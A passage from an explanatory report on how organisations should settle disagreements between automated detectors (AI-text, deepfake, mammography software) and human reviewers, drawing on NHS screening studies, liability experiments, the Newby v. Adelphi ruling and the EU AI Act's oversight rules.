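| Only the tool | 72% | 83% |
| Only the person | 5% | 3% |
| Neither | 1.5% | 2.5% |

When the tool and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is less convincing, as with two detectors of the same design. However, a flag from the tool alone becomes more convincing. In this version, most of the tool's false flags fall on clips that also look wrong to a person. If the reviewer sees nothing wrong, that common cause of a false flag is less likely. Once the tool has flagged a clip, the reviewer's opinion adds almost nothing, because the chance of a fake is about 80% whether or not they agree.

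If the reviewer and the detector tend to make different mistakes, as the students and detectors in Shykula and colleagues' test did on some generators, the figures shift slightly in the opposite direction. Even if the two never made the same mistake, a flag raised only by the detector would be right 67% of the time, and a suspicion held only by the reviewer would be right 8% of the time.

An organisation can find out how its staff's mistakes overlap with the tool's by having both judge the same test items separately and counting the items in each of the table's four groups. It should pay most attention to the tool's accuracy on disputed items, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy, as it was for the face-matching software in Kokje and colleagues' experiment.

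### The best case for each rule

The next table applies the rules to the 340 disputed clips, assuming that all mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Fakes let through | Genuine clips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The person prevails | 72 | 228 |
| The tool prevails | 12 | 28 |
| A third reviewer decides, with the same accuracy as the first | 34 | 77 |
| A third reviewer decides with outside evidence and is right 95% of the time | 4 | 13 |
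| No action until new evidence arrives | None yet | None yet, but 340 clips wait |

The person should prevail when they know something that the tool can't. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha in which merchants at a car-parts retailer could override software that forecast demand. Their overrides did harm on average but seemed to help for products with little sales history, where the software had less data. Detecting fakes is a different task, but a newsroom faces a similar situation when a clip is in a language missing from the detector's training data, or when a reporter has spoken to the person who filmed it. Organisations could therefore let staff overrule the tool only if they can name a fact it didn't have, so "it looks real to me" would not be enough.

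Letting the tool prevail is easiest to justify when tests on the organisation's own material show that it is right more often than the person on disputed items, and when mistakes can be undone quickly. A bank can quickly release a payment it has held for an hour, for example, but a penalty on a student's record is harder to reverse. Letting the tool prevail then reduces mistakes and also saves a lot of work, since nobody has to review anything again.

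The rule becomes dangerous when the tool's accuracy changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's software detected 54.1% of cancers in older scans, including those diagnosed up to 39 months later, while the first human reader detected 43.7% with a similar false positive rate. In a 2023 test on live scans, in which nobody acted on the software's results, it at first recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another. These rates were two to three times those of the first readers, who recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the software's threshold for recommending a recall, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

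Letting the tool overrule human suspicions can cause real cases to be missed. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* analysed 2,257 screening examinations that had led radiologists to recall the woman, and worked out what would have happened if software could cancel a recall. At the lowest cutoff, it would have spared about 600 women an unnecessary recall but dismissed 17 of the 295 cancerous growths that the radiologists had correctly flagged. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a medical judgement that can't be made from the software's accuracy alone.

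A third reviewer is worth having only if they are better than the first or have better evidence. In the table, a third reviewer with the first one's accuracy makes about 110 mistakes, compared with 40 if the tool's verdict always stands. One who is right 95% of the time makes 17, but has to check all 340 clips. The desk could instead accept the tool's verdict when it clears a clip, and send that reviewer only the 100 clips that the tool alone flagged. It would still make 17 mistakes, with less than a third of the reviewing. However, about 16 of those mistakes would be fakes that got through, compared with four if the reviewer checked everything, so this arrangement suits a university better than a newsroom in an election week.

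There is some evidence from live use that extra review can help. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, two people read each mammogram as usual, and software then flagged some scans for an additional human review. Over three phases, the software flagged 2,606 of 28,811 scans. The extra reviews led to 70 more recalls and the detection of 24 more cancers, about one for every 109 flags. Before the final phase, the developers raised the software's threshold to match the number of reviews staff could handle, which cut the share of flagged scans from about 11% to 7.4%.

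Waiting for new evidence is best when a wrong decision is hard to undo and a delay does little harm. In this example, an essay that only the tool flags has a 72% chance of being AI-written. If the lecturer then finds that a cited book doesn't exist, this finding raises the chance to 96%, using the likelihood ratio of ten assumed earlier. That is just above the 95% that the university requires, which neither the flag nor the lecturer's doubts would have reached.

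However, during a wait for more evidence, a newsroom treats the clip as unusable and a bank's customer can't pay. The organisation should therefore decide beforehand what happens to the item during the wait, who has to look for the evidence, and when the wait ends. For example, if a bank's call-back fails all day, somebody has to release or refuse the payment.

### Arbitration in NHS breast screening

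The largest test of a third opinion comes from the breast screening programme of the National Health Service (NHS), the UK's public health system. Two people read each mammogram, and an arbitration panel can decide whether to recall the woman. Some centres send the panel only the cases where the readers disagree, while others also send the cases that both would recall.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to arbitration when software replaces the second reader. They started with past scans from 50,000 women at two London centres, and 45,602 women remained after exclusions. For each woman, they compared the opinions of the two original readers with those of the first original reader and Google's software. Then 22 accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that required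 it under the centres' rules. Of these, 3,449 had two human opinions and 5,283 had one human and one software opinion. The study did not affect the women's care. Several of the researchers worked for Google, and a public research body funded the study.

The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the scan. These included interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round three years later, many of which the original readers could not have been expected to see. The "before" figures in the table count a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

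| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and software, before | Person and software, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

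Arbitration removed most of the false recalls. However, the software had also picked up many cancers years early, and the arbitration panels dismissed most of those findings. The final results were noninferior to those of two human readers, using a margin of five percentage points, but the software did not lead to earlier detection.

In the companion study, which covered five screening services, a person and the software together caught 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had caught. The study simulated the change and estimated that 18% to 20% more cancers would be detected. With real arbitrators at two of the centres, the detection rate rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, an increase that could be due to chance. The two studies defined some things differently, but the simulation probably overstated the gain.

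The panels overruled 93 recalls that the software had got right. Xi and Golden (2026) describe these as mistakes by the panels in Google's own summary, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. The paper gives the same count, but its details are more favourable to the panels. Screening found 13 of the 93 cancers at the time, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the women. The software marked only the right place in 24 of these cases, and the right place plus at least one wrong one in 20. In four, it found one of several cancers, and in the other 36 it marked the wrong place entirely.

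In those 36 cases, the software was right that the woman had cancer, but the panel may have been right that the marked spot showed nothing. Recalling her for further tests might still have found the cancer, but an arbitrator could hardly have known that. It is therefore fairer to say that the panels dismissed between 24 and 48 findings that they could have confirmed by looking at the marks, plus perhaps a few among the nine women whose cancers nobody could locate.

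These cases must be weighed against the 2,307 healthy women whom the software flagged for recall but the panels did not recall. These women made up 96% of the 2,400 whose recalls the panels overruled. Following the software every time would have meant about 25 unnecessary recalls for each additional woman with cancer. Those recalls would have found cancer far less often than the recalls made in the same part of the study, about one in five of which led to a cancer diagnosis.

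The study offers some clues about which of the 2,400 deserved a second thought. Three-quarters of the 93 women had scans from an earlier screening round, compared with half of all the women in the software's arbitration cases. The panels, unlike the software, looked at those older scans. A cancer that has hardly changed in three years can look harmless next to the old picture, though the study can't show that this was the reason. The software had also put nearly three times as many false marks on these women's scans as on those where the panel accepted a correct recall, which may have made it look unreliable. The panels saw the marks without any score, so they couldn't tell which one the software rated highest.

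The researchers suggest, in effect, combining the rules. Scans that the software rates highest could go to recall without arbitration, so that the tool's rating prevails only where it is most reliable. Women whose cases remain doubtful could have extra imaging or an earlier appointment, which would give the next reviewer new evidence.

Using the software also gave the arbitration panels more work. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. The centres would still have saved 36% and 44% of reading time, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, because the software replaced a whole reader. As with MASAI, an organisation with only one reader would not save this time.

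### Choosing and briefing the third reviewer

An organisation first has to decide whether the third reviewer should know which opinion came from the software. The NHS panels knew, because the software's marks appeared on the images, and the researchers accept that this may have biased them. Hiding the source would remove that bias, but it would also remove useful information. In the example of 1,000 clips, a reviewer who knows only that either the software or the person suspects a clip, but not both, can put the chance of a fake at 25%. If the reviewer knows which one suspects it, the chance is either 72% or 5%, depending on which it is.

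The reviewer can look at the item and record a judgement before seeing what the tool and the first person decided, and which opinion came from which. This keeps the first judgement independent and still lets the reviewer use the earlier opinions. The NHS panels looked at the scans before they saw the software's marks or the first reader's notes, but they recorded only one decision, so nobody can tell how often the marks changed their minds.

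Research on human readers supports the independent first look. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see the first reader's decision copied some of the recalls. Those cases were not sent to arbitration, which probably raised the number of false alarms. The effect on cancer detection was unclear. *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia* describes two stricter arrangements for settling disagreements about children's chest X-rays. In one, two arbitrators read the image separately and learned about earlier conclusions only if they disagreed and had to discuss the image. In the other, the most experienced arbitrator available decided alone without knowing the earlier conclusions.

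Organisations tend to give seniority more weight than it deserves. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examined 83,265 Scottish screening examinations in which the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with a first reader who was more experienced than they were, and less often with one who was less experienced. But the level of agreement had no significant link with the cancer detection rate or the recall rate, so there was no sign that patients benefited from this apparent deference to experience.

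An arbitrator should be someone who has done well on items with known answers or has access to evidence that the others lacked. A junior researcher who can trace a clip to its first upload may be a better choice than the editor-in-chief. The arbitrator also shouldn't work for either of the people whose judgement is in question. In practice, a senior person often has to take part because they can authorise the next step. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a procedure in which two readers first judge the scans without the software's result. They see it only at a final discussion, where the screening programme's director joins them. If a newsroom does the same, the senior editor could speak last so that the others don't simply agree with them.

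The table of rules shows that new information matters most when the third reviewer is no better a judge than the first. But extra information can also mislead, as the older scans in the NHS study show.

### When the paperwork favours one answer

A rule that gives staff the final decision has little effect if agreeing with the tool is much easier than disagreeing. Suppose a moderator reviews 40 flags a day, doubts ten of them, and has to spend 15 minutes writing a reason for each flag they reject. Rejecting all ten would take two and a half hours, while accepting them requires no writing. On a busy day, the moderator is likely to reject only the flags that are most clearly wrong.

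The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. IPIC isn't a detection tool, but officials must still choose whether to follow its recommendations. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that they must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group based this on documents it obtained through freedom of information requests. In a complaint the group made to a UK regulator, lawyers for some of the people affected report that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons.

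Privacy International opposes the system, and the documents it describes don't include acceptance rates, so they don't show how many decisions the paperwork changed. But having to give reasons only for rejecting a recommendation clearly puts pressure on officials to accept. It also means that someone who later examines the records couldn't tell whether an official checked a recommendation before agreeing with it.

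Lack of time and fear of blame can also discourage staff from overruling a tool, even when they don't have to fill in a form. Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they did so in just under one case in 100. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. The low figure alone doesn't prove over-reliance, but these reasons have nothing to do with the software's accuracy. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a study of the same system, also attributes the way clerks oversaw it to policy, the organisation of the work, the technology and the clerks' own professional standing.

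*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) offers a theory of why fear of blame matters, in which a mistake feels worse to people if they made it against the software's recommendation. A doctor might order a test they think unnecessary because they would feel worse about missing a disease if the software had advised the test. People therefore follow recommendations more than their own information justifies. The proposed remedy is to change what the software reports, for example by withholding a recommendation when it is least certain, much as a detector does when it returns "inconclusive".

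Pressure to accept the tool's results can improve accuracy for a while. In the example of 340 disputed clips, the tool is right on 300, so a form that discourages staff from overruling it would prevent many mistakes. But the form still discourages them after the tool's accuracy has dropped to the reviewer's level, and the drop is harder to notice because staff go on accepting the results.

Paperwork can also discourage people from accepting a tool's findings, as it may have in the NHS study. To recall a woman, panels had to draw a box around the suspicious area and record the type of growth, how visible it was and how likely it was to be cancer. They didn't have to do this to overrule the software's recall. The same forms applied when both original readers were human, so they don't explain why the software's findings in particular fared badly. But they made it slightly easier to dismiss a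 faint mark than to confirm it. The NHS's record system also required a reason for every recall, which the software couldn't supply, so a person who trusted its finding would have had to come up with one.

A fairer rule is to require a reason for the decision that can do the most harm, whatever the tool reported. A university would ask for a written reason before opening a case against a student, whether or not the detector had flagged the essay. A bank would ask for one before releasing a large payment to a new account. An organisation that wants to learn from disagreements can ask for one or two sentences on every disputed item, including those where the reviewer ends up accepting the tool's result. The desk in the example would write 340 short notes per 1,000 clips. If that is too many, it can ask for notes on a random third of the disputed clips, chosen after the reviewer has decided,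 so that nobody can avoid the work by agreeing with the tool.

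## Who is responsible for the decision

A written reason shows who made a decision, but that person may not have caused the mistake. Suppose a vendor advertises a false positive rate of 1%, but the true rate on one university's essays is 4%, so the detector wrongly flags four times as many honest students as the university expected. A lecturer who accuses one of those students can be held responsible for not asking about drafts, but could hardly have known about the higher rate. The manager who bought the tool could have found it by running the detector on 300 essays from before ChatGPT, which would have produced about 12 wrong flags instead of the three expected at the advertised rate.

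| Party | What they control | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Training data, accuracy claims, updates, and the information shown with a score | Claims its tests don't support, and changes without notice |
| Manager who bought the tool | Which material it checks, the score at which staff must act, and the number of reviewers | Skipping the local test, or creating more flags than staff can check |
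| Member of staff who decides | What other evidence to gather, and whether to act | Acting on the score alone when there was time to do more |
| Reviewer or appeal panel | A fresh look at the evidence | Repeating the first decision without examining it |
| Institution | Rules, staffing, training and remedies | Giving people duties without the time or power to carry them out |

The table covers who can fairly be blamed for a mistake. Legal liability depends on contracts and national law. The institution should put the mistake right for the person affected, whoever caused it, because a student has no dealings with the vendor and can't tell which party was at fault.

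### Blame for the person nearest the decision

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. An indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

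A lecturer who takes "100% AI" as proof is in a similar position if nobody has explained what the figure measures. The same is true of the Arup employee who sent the money after the fake meeting. He ignored his doubts, but the company decided whether one person could make 15 large transfers without a call-back.

In medicine, too, responsibility tends to fall on the person at the end of the process. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the field, reports that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, although developers, manufacturers and hospitals share control over AI tools. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

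Vendors of text detectors say that the decision belongs to the user. Turnitin warns in *AI Writing Detection* that its result "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". In its longer guidance, the company adds that it does not determine misconduct and that the instructor makes the final decision.

The warning is good advice, but it makes the lecturer responsible for a score that nobody can fully explain. Turnitin acknowledges that its model's individual predictions may not have simple explanations. The company also sets the threshold for labelling a sentence as AI, so a university controls only what it does after seeing the overall percentage. Lecturers can formally comply with the warning by noting that the essay read like AI, but this adds very little evidence, as the worked example of bland prose showed.

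Mount Royal University's *Advisory* argues that a detector score can't prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, partly because Turnitin disclaims that use. This is too strong mathematically, because the standard requires only a probability above 50%, and the chance that a flag was right in the earlier example ranged from 48% to 91%, depending on how many essays AI wrote. But a panel rarely knows which end of that range is closer to the truth, and this uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution than Turnitin's disclaimer.

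In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies help to justify poor tools because an agency can answer any complaint about a tool by pointing out that a person has the final say. Before an agency uses a tool, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that its plan for human oversight works, and to open both to public review.

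Much of the evidence on detection supports Green's first point, including the experiment in which people did worse than the accurate lie detector advising them. But a bank employee who rings a customer back has evidence that those people lacked. Green's argument is therefore much stronger against simply instructing that "staff make the final decision" than against a procedure that requires staff to gather new evidence.

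### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

Researchers have tested who gets the blame by asking members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about patients or their families suing radiologists over a missed abnormality. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI. The table shows results for a missed brain bleed.

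| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed | 50% |
| Both missed it, and participants learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants judged it much more harshly when a correct tool had contradicted the radiologist. They judged it slightly less harshly when the tool had made the same mistake, and less harshly still when they also knew that the tool was fallible.

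*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment, in which the AI found the bleed in every version and the radiologist overruled it. The patient won the support of 106 of the 142 people (74.7%) who read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read that the radiologist looked once without the AI and again with it. Reading the scan twice removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although the patient came to the same harm.

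A hospital might therefore adopt two readings to protect itself in court without making patients any safer, since judging before seeing the AI's result made no significant difference to accuracy in the experiments described earlier. The extra reading would at least record the radiologist's own judgement.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such judgements discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then suffer anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests, as many healthy women would have if the NHS arbitration panels had always followed the software.

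Participants read a short summary and answered alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors. AJMC (2026) reports that the second study can't predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Other experiments have varied whether a doctor accepts AI advice on treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated a study of 2,000 Americans by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). In the scenario, a doctor consults AI about a chemotherapy dose and accepts or rejects its advice, and the patient comes to harm. In the new study, 1,202 Americans used a seven-point scale to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

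| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were rated 0.42 points higher when the AI supported their decision, whichever dose they gave, and 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose, whatever the AI had advised. These differences are modest, and all four averages are above the middle of the scale. German doctors, standing in for the experts that German courts appoint, also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice below one who accepted it.

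These results apply only partly to essays. In the radiology cases, the harm came from ignoring a correct flag, whereas the worst risk for a student is that a lecturer follows a wrong one. The chemotherapy study is closer, because some doctors did harm by following the AI. If people judge lecturers the same way, a lecturer who wrongly accuses a student because of a detector's flag will get less blame than one who does so on a hunch. Following the tool would then be safer for the lecturer, even if it harmed the student.

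### Whether one named person should decide

Organisations have good reasons to keep a named person in charge of the decision. A student can give that person an explanation that no score includes, and the person can change their mind. An appeal also depends on someone being able to state the reasons for the decision. Knowing that they will have to answer for a decision can also make people more careful. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers on a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

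Making a named person responsible for a decision may not improve it, because that person may be a worse judge than the tool, as in the earlier example of disputed clips. Naming someone can also be a formality if staff have no time to overrule the tool. And accountability can make people less willing to correct the tool, as it may have done with the Polish job-centre clerks who feared blame for changing the software's answer.

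These replies are more persuasive for some decisions than for others. When software holds a payment automatically, the employee on duty hasn't decided anything, so the hold should be recorded under the name of the manager who set the threshold. If the employee releases the payment after the call-back, the release should be recorded under the employee's name. A university can't leave a finding of misconduct to software in the same way, because somebody has to weigh the student's drafts and answers. The panel chair can fairly be held responsible for that finding, provided the chair had time to read the evidence and could clear the student without having to justify it to anyone senior.

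### Newby v. Adelphi University

A New York case in January 2026 shows what can happen when nobody is clearly in charge of the decision. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay in November 2024 with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin's result was 100%, and his professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI. According to the report, Newby denied that AI had written the essay but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant.

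That answer needed a follow-up question about which Grammarly features Newby had used, because Turnitin says its detector mostly ignores Grammarly's spelling and grammar corrections but will probably flag text that Grammarly's AI features have drafted or paraphrased. The ruling does not mention anyone asking him this.

Newby sent the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, a written denial. Newby's parents had run the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%. In early December Lacombe told Newby that Oelze had found him responsible and that he must attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to consider the file and make its own decision, and advised him to object. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who rejected the appeal two days later and wrote that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

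Newby took the university to the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. Such courts don't decide again whether a student cheated. They ask whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules in substance. Justice Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, found four faults:

- Oelze's email undermined the accusation, which left the finding and the rejected appeal without a valid basis.
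- Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, a right under its code of conduct. The university argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied.
- Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- Lacombe had issued the original decision and also handled the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not used AI, but the ruling contains no finding on that or on Turnitin's accuracy. It also doesn't decide whether a university that followed its rules could rely mainly on a score of 100%.

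The other detectors' results may have deserved little weight. If a detector misses half of all AI-written essays and nearly always clears human-written ones, a negative result from it only halves the odds that AI wrote the essay. An officer could have explained that in two sentences, and Newby would then have had an argument to respond to.

### What the student complaints body looks for

In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) also examines how a university reached its decision. According to the OIA's *Casework note*, a university should tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so, and share all the evidence, including any detector report. Staff should weigh the report's strengths and limitations against other evidence. They should consider whether a disability or a first language other than English has affected the student's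 writing style, and explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough.

The anonymised case summaries in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) show how universities fall short.

| What the university relied on | What the OIA criticised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An oral examination after a Turnitin flag | Showed the student no evidence beforehand and didn't ask how they had worked | Upheld |
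| A detector report and a comparison with other essays | Withheld some of the comparison and gave too few reasons | Upheld |
| A Turnitin score and an oral examination | Misreported the student's answers and didn't ask for drafts | Partly upheld |
| A Turnitin flag and references that didn't exist | Didn't explain why it rejected the student's evidence | Settled, with an offer to reconsider |
| The student's admission, notes and answers | Nothing | Not upheld |

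The student in the second case, who is autistic, told the OIA that the same detector had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as genuine. The university reconsidered the new case and found no misconduct. In the third case, the panel claimed that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA could check this claim because it had the full transcript, which showed that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms.

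The case of the missing references is the hardest. The student said they had probably recorded their sources wrongly, and gave the university the correct ones along with earlier versions of the essay. Under the figures assumed in the section on procedures, a reference that doesn't exist multiplies the odds of AI writing by ten, and a full version history divides them by ten. If the earlier versions amounted to a full history, the two cancel out and the odds return to what they were after the flag. The university may have had good grounds to doubt the drafts, but its decision did not discuss them, so the OIA could not tell.

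In the fifth case, the student complained of receiving no credit for being honest. The OIA accepted the university's decision because the university had considered the student's notes, written responses and answers in person, and had already drawn the student's attention to its AI rules. The summary does not describe the detector as having any role.

These cases don't show how often universities make wrong decisions, because they come from students who complained. The OIA's *Sharing learning from complaints* describes the number of AI cases as small but growing, and the casework note suggests that students with light penalties may be less likely to complain.

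### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these ideas into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Staff need authority because training doesn't help them if they find it much harder to reject a tool's result than to accept it.

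Many detection tools fall outside these rules, because the Act lists high-risk systems by what they are for.

| Use | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Police software that evaluates the reliability of evidence | Yes, which would seem to include a deepfake detector used in an investigation |
| Searching for a person's face in a crowd or database at a distance | Yes, as remote biometric identification |
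| Confirming that a traveller matches their own passport | Not under that heading, since the Act excludes simple verification |
| Monitoring students for forbidden behaviour during tests | Yes |
| Checking take-home essays for AI text | Unclear, because an essay may not count as a test |
| Detecting financial fraud | Generally no, and the rule on credit scoring expressly exempts it |
| Checking clips in a newsroom | Not listed |
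| Reading mammograms | Generally yes, through the rules on medical devices |

A provider can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. An essay detector's vendor might argue this, since its guidance already leaves the decision to the lecturer.

The strictest oversight rule applies to remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which could leave many of the cases where a wrong match does most harm outside the rule.

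A second officer's check helps mainly when it is made separately from the first. Suppose software scans 100,000 faces, ten of them on a watch list, and correctly matches nine but wrongly matches 100 other people. Only 8% of its matches are right. If an officer confirms 90% of the right matches and 20% of the wrong ones, 29% of the confirmed matches are right. If a second officer of equal skill checks independently and both must agree, the share rises to 65%, though the officers also miss slightly more people on the watch list. If the second officer copies the first, the share stays at 29%.

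None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A police deepfake detector would normally fall under the first date and mammography software under the second.

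### Allocating duties and keeping a record

An organisation can assign these duties without waiting for the law. The table shows how a university that keeps a text detector might do it.

| Who | Duty | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, by contract | Report error rates by type of text and give notice of updates | Dated notices and test reports |
| Manager of the tool | Test it on old essays after each update, choose the score at which staff act, and limit the number of flags | A signed test result |
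| Lecturer | Note a first judgement before opening the score, ask for drafts, talk to the student, and close or refer the case | The case record |
| Panel chair | Share the evidence, hear the student and decide | A decision with reasons |
| Appeal officer with no earlier role | Consider the objections and any new evidence | A separate decision with reasons |
| Senior officer for the university | Fund the staff time, correct mistakes and withdraw the tool if it exceeds the agreed error rate | Yearly figures on flags, findings and successful appeals |

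The panel chair is responsible for the finding, but if an appeal succeeds, someone should also ask which earlier duty was not carried out properly. To make that possible, the case record needs enough detail for someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct the decision. An invented record for one essay might read as follows.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Score and what it measures | 62% of sentences labelled AI |
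| Tool, version and date | Detector X, version 4.2, run on 9 November |
| Threshold | Staff look into scores of 40% or more, a limit the tool's manager set on 1 September |
| Known error rate | Four wrong flags on 600 old essays |
| First judgement | No concern on reading, before seeing the score |
| Other evidence | Drafts from 2 to 8 November, all references found, and clear answers to six of seven questions |
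| Shared with the student | Detector report and list of questions, on 12 November |
| Decision and reasons | No case, because the drafts show the argument developing over six days |
| Name | The lecturer who closed the case |

The version and date matter because a later run may give a different score. Turnitin updated its English model in October 2026, and the newer model will score any essay that is resubmitted. If the vendor gives no version number, the date has to take its place. Students can't see Turnitin's result, but a lecturer can download the report as a PDF, file a copy and send one to the student.

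Someone who handles no cases could read 20 records a term, including records of cases that staff closed. If most of the recorded reasons just restate the score, the lecturers may need training, or the manager may be sending them more flags than they can look into. The reader can tell which by comparing the records with the number of flags each lecturer received that week.

The university also has to keep its records long enough to use them in a court case. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Newby went to court more than seven months after Adelphi rejected his appeal, so a university that deleted its records after six months could have lost its evidence before the case began.
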